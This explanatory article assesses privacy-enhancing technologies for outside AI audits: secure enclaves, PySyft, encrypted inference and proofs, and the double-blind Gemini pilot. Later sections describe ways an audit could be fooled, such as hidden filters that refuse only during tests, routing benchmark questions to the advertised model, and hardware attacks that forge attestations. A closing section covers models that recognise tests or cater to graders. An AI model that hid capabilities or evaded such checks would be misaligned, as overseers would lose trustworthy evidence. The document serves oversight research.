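# Criticisms of Andrew Trask's privacy-enhancing-technology approach to AI oversight

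## What does Trask propose, and where has it been tried?

Andrew Trask is an artificial intelligence researcher who works on ways to learn from data without obtaining a copy of it. He founded OpenMined, a nonprofit that has developed open-source privacy software since 2017. The Foresight Institute's profile *Andrew Trask* names him as OpenMined's executive director, and GovAI's *Andrew Trask* describes him as a senior research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Both roles are relevant to readers of his work on AI oversight because the most recent trial of OpenMined's software was conducted on a Google model.

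AI companies guard much of what an outside examiner would want to see, including their models' weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), logs of what users did, and code. Trask argues that outsiders can still check these systems by using privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which are technical methods for computing on information, or proving facts about it, without revealing all of it. He and several coauthors have fitted PETs into a framework they call structured transparency, which aims to let people use information for an agreed purpose while preventing other uses.

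To test whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, an evaluator writes a set of prompts. If she sends them through the company's API, the interface through which customers' software reaches the model, the company receives them in plain text. Some may then end up in the next model's training data, after which a good score means little. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 31 models, which they interpret as showing that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half.

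The evaluator could instead ask for the weights and run the test on her own machines, but this puts the company's weights at risk, and companies rarely agree to it. Trask and his coauthors know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. The remaining options are contracts and promises not to log the prompts, which depend on trust. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the same trade-off from Google DeepMind's side, but say such safeguards "have long kept external test prompts confidential".

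OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, which Trask and colleagues published in 2023, describes older compromises. An organisation can bring the auditor into its building. The US government does this at its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where vetted researchers leave their electronics outside, work at a secure computer and receive their results only after staff have reviewed the project. Or a company can build an API that answers a fixed set of questions. This is cheaper, but a researcher with a different question has to wait for the company's engineers to add it.

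### Four problems with sharing information

Trask and his coauthors see a general difficulty behind all this, the copy problem. Once someone has received information, no technical barrier stops them from passing it on or misusing it, although a court might punish them afterwards. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) concede in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* that the problem "can never truly be solved", but they expect digital tools, together with law and social pressure, to reduce the harm it does.

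The bundling problem makes matters worse, because proving one fact can require revealing others. Someone entering a bar only has to prove that she is old enough, but the driver's licence she shows also reveals her name, address, height and eye colour. If she cut out the date of birth and showed only that, the doorman couldn't tell it was hers without the photograph and the rest of the card.

The edit problem arises when the holder of information alters it before sending it and the recipient cannot tell. Trask and colleagues added this problem in a revised version of their 2020 text. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which Trask co-wrote, gives the example of an audited AI model, whose recipient may want proof that nobody has modified it since the audit.

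The usual remedy is a trusted inspector who sees everything and reports only the relevant part. But the inspector knows more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so somebody has to watch the inspector, and somebody else has to watch that person. Trask and his coauthors call this the recursive oversight problem.

### Five parts, and tools for each

Structured transparency begins with a decision about who should know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. Older practices with the same aim include the secret ballot, which gives the public a count without revealing how anyone voted, and the sniffer dog, which can clear a suitcase without anyone opening it. The 2020 paper leaves the decision about who should know what to the people concerned and divides its enforcement into five parts. The table matches these parts to tools and AI audits, mostly following Bluemke and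 colleagues.

| Part | What it guarantees | Typical tools | Step in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | A party can compute on information without being able to read it | Homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation, secure enclaves | The evaluator tests the model without obtaining its weights |
| Output privacy | The recipient of a result cannot work back to the inputs | Differential privacy | The auditor's statistics do not expose single users or help anyone reconstruct the model |
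| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs | The company proves which version of the model it supplied |
| Output verification | The recipient can check how the result came about | Zero-knowledge proofs, attestation | The evaluator confirms that her own test code ran, unaltered |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake in the information has a guarantee about its use | Secure multi-party computation, joint approval rules | The test runs only after each party has approved it |

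Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but requires heavy computation. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, but requires them to exchange a great many messages. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true, for instance that a computation ran correctly, without revealing anything else. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics, which strictly limits what a reader can infer about any one person. The limit on the total leakage from all queries is called the privacy budget. Federated learning, which OpenMined first wrote its software to do, sends the computation to wherever the data already are.

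Trask's trials with language models used a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a processor designed to hide its contents even from the machine's operator. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a private key from them and uses that key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. A remote user can read this signed report, called an attestation, before deciding whether to trust the software with their data.

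An enclave on its own protects one customer against a cloud provider. Trask and colleagues extend this to two parties who distrust each other, using a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation and then upload their balances. A safety test works the same way, with one party supplying model weights and the other supplying prompts, except that each party also supplies code it may want to keep private.

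### How an audit runs in PySyft

PySyft is OpenMined's open-source software for proposing, approving and running computations on another party's private assets. OpenMined's 2023 tutorial shows the simplest case. An AI company loads a log of its model's answers onto a server it controls, along with a mock log that has the same columns and size but invented values. The auditor downloads only the mock log, uses it to write a few lines of Python that measure how toxic the answers are, and submits the code as a request. The company reads the code, tries it on the mock log, may ask for changes, and approves or refuses the request. If the company approves, the code runs on the real log, and the auditor downloads the toxicity scores without seeing any real entries.

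In this version, the auditor has to trust the company's claim that the log is genuine. The tutorial sketches four more elaborate setups. Some let the auditor ask more questions, and some add checks on the assets.

With an enclave, both parties must approve the code before it runs. One party starts and pays for the enclave, which gives it only one extra power, to switch the enclave off. Both parties request the attestation. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the test so that each can write code that works with the other's, and then they upload the real assets and the final code. Either party may black out lines that contain trade secrets, as long as those lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A companion tool, syft-restrict, checks that the hidden lines meet this condition. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the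 code and releases the result to whichever party they chose beforehand.

### Recommendation algorithms at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

The earliest of three relevant trials involved social media algorithms. On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, under which governments and online platforms promised to work against terrorist and violent extremist content and to review the algorithms that might steer users towards it. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced a project with OpenMined to build tools for studying such algorithms from outside. AmCham New Zealand quoted Trask as optimistic that the project would set a precedent for using PETs to overcome the privacy and security obstacles to this kind of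 study.

*OpenMined*, an entry in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance tools, describes the project's first phase, which ended in November 2023. OpenMined installed PySyft at LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion. Four outside researchers queried logs of how users had interacted with the companies' recommender systems. PySyft applied differential privacy to the answers, within a privacy budget the data owner had set.

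Twitter's role is less clear. Bluemke and colleagues (2023) expected audits at Twitter and Microsoft, and Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, mention a collaboration with Twitter similar to the one with Dailymotion. The government entry lists Twitter as a founding partner but not as a place where the software ran. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* gives findings only for Dailymotion and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

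Dailymotion's data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. The researchers proposed comparing this with scores for how suggestive the videos were. They sent their code with an explanation of the method, and Dailymotion approved the proposal. Beers and Toner report that the platform's algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. OpenMined adds that the top tenth of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of all recommendations, a more uneven spread than at LinkedIn.

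These findings concern systems that real people use, and the researchers reached them without the long legal review that such access normally requires. But the findings are narrow, because the researchers worked on logs that the companies had prepared, and none of the analyses that OpenMined lists concerns terrorist content, which the Christchurch Call was created to address.

### A rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

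Testing a language model adds a difficulty that was absent at Dailymotion, because the evaluator also has data to keep secret. In 2024 OpenMined tried the two-sided arrangement with staff from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. Neither used confidential material. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, in place of its own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, replaced the institute's secret data.

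Each organisation ran a PySyft server that held its asset and a mock version of it. The enclave was a third machine, hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an NVIDIA H100 AI processor. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed the code. The two servers then sent the model and questions to the enclave over encrypted channels, and the researcher who had started the evaluation received the result. Transfer and execution took 71 seconds of the 28-minute session.

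Trask and colleagues wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a joint computation and enforce the agreement, so stand-ins were good enough. The pilot could not show whether a company's security staff would let valuable weights into such a machine. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture. Beers and Toner called the exercise a success and considered the foundational research problems solved, with engineering left to do. OpenMined was later more reserved, writing in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot gave useful feedback but did not reach the central milestone, in which two organisations protect assets that are actually confidential.

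### Double-blind tests of a Gemini model

On 27 August 2026, OpenMined and its partners announced that two evaluators had separately tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in double-blind evaluations. In this kind of evaluation, the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test prompts.

One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Its prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons. They covered hazards from chemical and biological weapons to cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Google streamed the weights into an enclave with a single H100 on its own cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which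 its staff then graded. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

Both sides had real secrets at stake this time, a large step from GPT-2 and five public questions. But the model was a modest one that had been generally available for more than a year. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites Google's description of it as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family. Trask and colleagues also disclose gaps in the arrangement, including that AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code and that Google had a role in verifying the attestation.

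MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment and that nobody published a safety score for Gemini. Outsiders therefore know that the procedure was completed, but not how the model performed. Their knowledge of the procedure comes from the participants. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, all from the five organisations involved, and 15 of them, including Trask, list Google as an affiliation. AVERI took no payment for the work.

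Critics raise four objections, though most are discussing the technologies or remote audits in general, not Trask's work. Private computation may cost too much for the largest models. Secure hardware may not deserve the trust that evaluators and developers place in it. A computation may run correctly and still give an unreliable audit result. Finally, this kind of access may be too limited for a deep audit.

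## Can private computation handle frontier models, and can its hardware be trusted?

Structured transparency allows for several tools, but Trask's trials with language models have relied on secure enclaves. Cryptographic methods don't require anyone to trust a chip, but they are slow, as Bluemke and colleagues, including Trask, acknowledged in 2023. Most later complaints about overhead come from people who build private-computation systems and are describing their own field, not Trask's work.

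### Why encrypted computation is slow

Homomorphic encryption packs numbers into very large polynomials, which a computer can add, multiply and rearrange without decrypting them. These operations are enough to multiply matrices, which is most of what a language model does. But the model also uses functions such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions using exponentials and division. Programmers have to replace such functions with polynomial approximations.

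Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* that a wider range of inputs requires a more complex polynomial. Language models make this worse because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. Each multiplication also uses up some of the encrypted data's capacity for further multiplications, so the computer must keep refreshing the data through a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping.

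Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). This took 366.4 seconds on one NVIDIA H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 for a prompt of the same length, and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 processors.

These times cover only processing the prompt. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another encrypted pass. The arrangement would suit an evaluator who wants to hide her prompts, since the company could keep the weights on its own server. However, Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, so she would have no proof that the company had run the right model.

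Secure multi-party computation splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to different servers. The servers can add shares on their own, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them or to compute a softmax, and a language model does both in every layer for every token. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite about 285 GB of traffic for one such system, Iron, and 60 GB for another, BOLT.

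The reported time per token for LLaMA-7B, an older Meta model, is about five minutes with a system called PUMA and eight with BumbleBee. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security assurance for hosted models, notes that PUMA's figure assumes three parties who all follow the protocol, and that most evaluations of cryptographic inference are limited to much smaller models.

A modest safety test might have 1,000 prompts with 300-token answers, or 300,000 tokens in total. At PUMA's speed of five minutes per token, for a model with only 7 billion parameters, generating them would take about two years and ten months. Dividing the work among 1,000 separate sets of servers would reduce that to 25 hours. PUMA is no longer the state of the art, and newer designs such as *FuseFSS* (2026) use graphics processors and do part of the work in advance, but they would have to be vastly faster than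 PUMA to make such tests practical for frontier models.

### Proofs have become much cheaper

A zero-knowledge proof of inference has to cover every step of the model's computation. The prover turns the run into equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and shows that they satisfy the equations. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion such values for a 32-billion-parameter model reading 16,384 tokens. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its results can vary with the hardware and with how the operator groups requests. Solberg therefore defines an exact integer version of the model and proves that version's output.

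The time needed to prove a model's inference has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose method that took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which zkLLM, a more specialised system, took 388.3 seconds to prove one complete inference by the same model. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one processor, and costs about 6.4 cents, to prove a run of 4,096 tokens through a model more than four times as large.

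Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The integer version also chooses the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, so an auditor would learn something reliable about the model a company offers only if the company offered the integer version.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. Anthropic's team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Each proof checks a single token by default.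 An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

| Method | Model and task | Hardware | Time | What stays hidden | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation (PUMA) | LLaMA-7B, one generated token | Three parties' servers | About 5 minutes | Prompts and weights | Duddu and He |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds | Prompts; weights stay with their owner | You and colleagues |
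| Proof without zero knowledge (Sable) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | Neither | Solberg |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | One H100 | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch | Weights | Solberg |

At FlashProve's rate, proving 1,000 exchanges of 1,024 tokens each would take less than three hours, so proofs are a realistic addition to an audit. They cannot replace the enclave in a double-blind evaluation, because the company sees the evaluator's prompts when it runs the model on them to produce the proof.

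### Enclaves are fast on one chip

An enclave avoids most of this overhead because the processor decrypts the data inside the protected area and computes on ordinary numbers. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5% in their account of the 2024 pilot and repeat the figure for the Gemini pilot. If the 1,000-prompt test took an hour on an ordinary processor, it would take 63 minutes in an enclave with a 5% slowdown.

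The figure comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and neither paper reports a measurement of its own. *SpliTEE* (2026) offers some independent evidence from small models running on Intel's TDX enclave technology without a graphics processor. Inference was about 14 times slower than on an unprotected graphics processor, compared with 13 times slower on an unprotected CPU, so the protection itself added about 8% to the running time.

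Duddu and He found that attestation took about a minute to measure the model at the start, then added less than 0.2% to running time. These tests do not check NVIDIA's number directly. Even if the true overhead were 20%, the one-hour test would take only 72 minutes.

Size is a more serious problem. The H100 in the Gemini pilot has 80 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models are growing beyond this size and will need clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections, which they have not yet tried but describe as their next milestone.

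Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that confidential computing on graphics processors did not yet support work spread over several chips, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. In 2024, Trask and colleagues also warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal proprietary details of a model, and called for research on this.

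Trask and colleagues now say that legal agreements and code review delay double-blind evaluations more than computing overhead does. This is convincing for a small model on one chip, but nobody in these pilots has measured the overhead for the largest models.

### What attestation asks people to trust

The evaluator's confidence in an enclave depends on a chain of checks, which Trask and colleagues describe. The chain starts with a signing key that each chip derives from its built-in secrets. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can tell a genuine chip's signature from a fake. A separate, temporary key encrypts the enclave's memory and disappears when the enclave stops.

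As the enclave starts up, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Measuring software means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs a report containing these hashes. The report also includes a random number chosen by the user, which shows that the report is new, and a public key that ties the user's encrypted connection to this particular enclave.

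The user then checks the signature and the random number, and compares each hash with the value she expects. She uploads her data only if everything matches.

Ideally, the expected values come from a reproducible build, which means anyone can compile the published source code and get an identical file with the same hash. Without one, as Trask and colleagues explain, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but not which one.

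The lowest layers, including the processor's microcode, are closed, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because the signature already depends on the same company's key, and because every customer gets the same code, which makes it hard to target any one customer.

### Faults found at WhatsApp

The usefulness of a valid attestation depends on what it measures. The security firm Trail of Bits audited a comparable system, WhatsApp's private inference, before its launch. That system uses AMD and NVIDIA enclaves to run AI features such as message summaries without letting Meta read the messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

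The enclave loaded some settings after the system had taken its measurements. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run code that recorded messages while the attestation still looked valid. The measurements also left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system, and a false table could have given an attacker access to protected memory. The system relied on the patch level that the firmware reported for itself, so an outdated and vulnerable machine could have passed as a current one. Finally, nothing in the attestation reports proved that they were recent. Someone who had broken into one enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely to impersonate a secure server.

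Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits concluded that the issues came from the implementation, not the concept of enclaves, but expected other deployments to have the same ones.

The audit did not cover PySyft. The design Trask and colleagues describe already addresses two of these faults by including a freshness check and tying the firmware version to the signing key. Finding out whether any unmeasured input remains in the finished system would take a similar audit. Trask and colleagues say that a vulnerability in any layer of the trusted software could defeat the enclave's guarantees.

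### Physical attacks and the collusion argument

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. They do not claim that enclaves remove the need for trust, only that a user who thinks collusion unlikely can be very confident in the result. They add that a provider who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data, because the keys stay inside dedicated hardware.

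Research published in autumn 2025 weakens this argument. The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks each used a device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM's device cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two cost less than $1,000. All three attacks required physical access to the server, but not the chip maker's help.

Battering RAM exposed protected data on Intel's older SGX enclaves and defeated AMD's attestation. WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key, which an attacker could use to sign false reports. Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail worked on current DDR5 memory and against Intel's TDX, which protected the host's memory in the Gemini pilot. It recovered attestation keys and used them to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing as well, so that an unprotected AI workload could appear protected.

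Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That may be reasonable for a company renting servers from a large cloud provider, whose guards and locked cages keep strangers out. But those measures give much less protection against the provider itself, which decides who enters the building. The attacks mean that a provider might not need an accomplice at the chip maker to get around the hardware's protections, though they do not show that any provider has done this or that it would be easy to do unnoticed in a working data centre.

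In 2024, before these attacks, Trask and colleagues wrote that earlier flaws had helped CPU enclaves mature and increased public trust in them. Better hardware may repeat that pattern. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing AI chips in enclosures that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. They want the enclosures to withstand even hostile governments, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

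### Google's several roles

The collusion argument is strongest when the cloud provider has no stake in the evaluation. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model under test and ran the cloud, so the evaluator was hiding her prompts from the company that had possession of the machine.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report used to reassure the evaluator. Trask and colleagues disclose this and accept that it "increases the trust placed in" Google. The pilot fell short of their own design, which calls for each participant to verify the report independently, without depending on another participant or a central service. If Google's service had wrongly approved an enclave, an evaluator who relied on it would have had little chance of noticing.

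Outsiders also cannot fully verify the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce the finished file and confirm its hash. Trask and colleagues intend to revisit this problem, along with the proprietary Google code that AVERI could not inspect. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

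The enclave still protected AVERI's prompts better than a promise not to keep logs would have. On an ordinary API, prompts can reach a training set through a misconfigured setting or an employee's mistake. In the pilot, they would probably have leaked only if someone at Google had deliberately subverted the enclave or its checks, or if the uninspected code had contained a serious fault. That is a real improvement for an evaluator mainly worried about accidental contamination, but it is much less reassuring for one who suspects the company of wanting to cheat.

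Hosting the test elsewhere would separate the roles. The 2024 rehearsal ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation. Neither company owned the model or the questions. Trask and colleagues pointed out that anyone could run the verification service, as long as the participants trusted them. But a neutral host would have physical control of the machine holding the weights. A developer worried about attacks like TEE.fail may prefer to keep its most valuable model in its own data centre, which would leave the evaluator with the same problem she had in the Gemini pilot.

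## Does a verified computation make the audit result reliable?

If the enclave works as designed and nobody has forged its attestation, the evaluator knows that the software both sides approved ran on the weights and prompts they uploaded. But an audit is usually meant to support the broader claim that a system people use behaves acceptably.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what the test covered, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected science benchmark that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Attestation is good evidence of what ran, but it cannot show that the test supports the claim. The company may serve the public a different model, hidden code may change the answers, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test,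 or the benchmark may be a poor measure of safety.

### The tested model and the deployed model

A company could put one set of weights in the enclave and serve another to its customers, even without meaning to deceive anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers who might substitute a smaller model to save money or reroute requests when a model is busy. Providers might also use a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Trask and colleagues do not describe any check that the Gemini weights in the enclave were the ones behind Google's public services.

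Cai and colleagues tested ways of detecting substitution from a model's answers alone. Their concern was customers of commercial APIs, not safety audits. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four open models from the text of their quantized versions, with 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing, although similar classifiers had earlier reached about 98% on unrelated models. Asking the models to identify themselves helped little. Their answers gave at most a family name and a developer, and a hidden instruction usually made them claim to be Meta's Llama.

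In another method, the auditor collects many answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model and measures how different the two sets are. She then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large. For the smaller models, this test caught quantized versions less than 20% of the time. The rate was usually close to 5%, which is how often the test would flag an honest provider.

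A provider can also mix models. If it sends a share *p* of requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one, the auditor samples answers *y* to a prompt *x* from this distribution:

P_mixed(y|x) = p · P_advertised(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_cheaper(y|x)

If a provider sends a fraction *p* of queries to the advertised model and the rest to another model, the mixture becomes almost impossible to distinguish from the advertised model as *p* approaches 1. The provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model.

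*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for catching this kind of mixing. Honest providers use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, but these differences mostly shift all the answers together. Occasionally substituting another model produces a few answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The method detected low rates of substitution with few queries and outperformed adapted versions of older tests.

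These comparisons need a trusted copy of the advertised model, which outsiders don't have for a closed model like Gemini. The evaluator could instead use an enclave to run some disposable prompts on the audited weights, then send the same prompts to the public API and compare the answers. She would not use her real test prompts for this. Trask and colleagues do not report trying this method. The comparison would give only statistical evidence about the model offered that day, and the company could change the model later.

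### A signed link between audit and deployment

A stronger approach is to record which model the auditor tested and make the deployed service prove that it runs the same one. Trask himself supported this idea in a 2023 paper on AI governance, written with Bluemke and other coauthors, which proposed a registry that would link deployed models to audited ones.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with much the same purpose. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and data. The company then uploads the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single aggregate result. It signs a statement that binds this result to hashes of the model, the code and the data, and publishes the statement in a public log.

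When the company later offers the model to users, it loads the weights into another enclave. That enclave fetches the signed statement from the log, compares hashes, and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a new attestation linking the model, its audit result, the user's prompt and the reply. A user who receives a harmful answer could show a regulator that the answer came from a model that had passed the audit.

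Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, sending 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Nitro had no graphics processor, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight and ran it on four CPU cores. The graphics processor in the table ran the model at 16 bits per weight.

| Measure | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | L40S graphics processor |
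|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At this speed, a test that generates 300,000 tokens would take about 45 hours and cost about $17. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches the price of the processor without an enclave. At the prices they give, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect a production version on GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

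The compression also weakens the link between the audit and the deployed model. The protocol allows a company to audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, as long as an enclave certifies that the compressed model was made from the full one. This certificate does not show that the two models behave alike. In the prototype, their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, although Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to context size as well as precision.

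Schnabl and colleagues also make one of the few criticisms aimed directly at Trask's organisation. They write that OpenMined's 2023 work on enclaves "lacks generality and reproducibility", but do not elaborate. The reproducibility criticism still partly applies to the Gemini pilot, because outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's finished build.

The demonstrations that tie a model's answers to a particular set of weights have used models with public weights. Attestable Audits used Llama-3.1-8B, and Anthropic's FlashProve used Llama 4 Maverick. The published accounts of the Gemini pilot describe no such link, so the link has not been demonstrated on a proprietary frontier model.

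Even with identical weights, the tested model would still differ from the product, because companies add prompts, filters and other safety measures to their models. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested both the API and the consumer version of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to measure how much safety the consumer version adds. Meta AI had no public API at the time, so the centre tested only its consumer version. Of 420 attacks, each spread over several messages, 145 (35%) ended with the system producing the harmful content in full. This pooled rate combines systems that nearly always refused with others that did much worse. An audit of weights in an enclave would therefore need to include a product's safeguards to support a claim about the product.

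### Code the evaluator cannot read

Blacked-out code may call only functions from an approved list. This rule relies on an argument by Trask and colleagues that even secret software consists of elementary operations that are not secret. For example, a company's inference code may be a long series of calls to public functions in PyTorch or JAX, two open-source libraries for building AI models. The order of the calls may be valuable, but anyone can inspect the functions.

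A function that adds two arrays of numbers could be on the approved list, but one that opens a connection to a server could not. If every function the hidden code can call keeps data inside the enclave, the hidden code does too. The evaluator can then approve code she cannot read without worrying that it will send her prompts to the company.

The Gemini team only partly carried out this plan. The model's software included Google's own implementations of some operations, and the team judged that rebuilding it entirely from open-source parts would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore had to accept some code without inspecting it or checking it against the approved list.

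An uninspected function might have sent AVERI's prompts out of the enclave. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, but this does not rule out other code opening an outside connection. AVERI had to rely on Google and the rest of the enclave's software to prevent that.

The approved list would do much less to prevent a false result, even if the team had applied it to every line. A company could write a filter that recognises questions about weapons and replaces the model's answer with a refusal. The filter would need only arithmetic and comparisons and would send nothing out, so it could pass the check. The attestation would correctly show that the approved code ran, including the hidden filter. The result would be accurate if the public product used the same filter, but misleading if the company had added it only for the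 test. There is no evidence that Google did this.

Schnabl and colleagues avoid much of this problem by allowing the model's code to be public and keeping only the weights secret. This suits a model whose software is already public better than one that runs on proprietary code. Sending disposable prompts to both the enclave and the public API and comparing the answers could also expose a filter that existed only in the enclave.

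Google also has to trust AVERI, whose staff graded the model's answers outside the enclave. The attestation covered how the model produced those answers but not the grading.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also act more safely because it detects that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in an evaluation and behave differently once deployed. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that a model that hides a dangerous capability may reach the public without adequate safeguards, and a model that hides undesirable tendencies may receive more autonomy than it should.

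A 2026 experiment measured a related problem, how far a model will go to please its grader. MINT Research reports that Apollo studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version followed the grader's preferences over the developer's 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. These figures come from a single scenario and do not measure how often o3 recognises a test. But they suggest that training can make a model more responsive to what a grader wants, which would make a good score less informative if the model also knew it was being graded.

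Double-blind testing offers only partial protection. A model cannot have memorised prompts that no model has ever processed, but it may still recognise a test from its wording. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent, with no context, looks more like a test question than ordinary use. Evaluators can make prompts more realistic, but using an enclave makes this neither easier nor harder.

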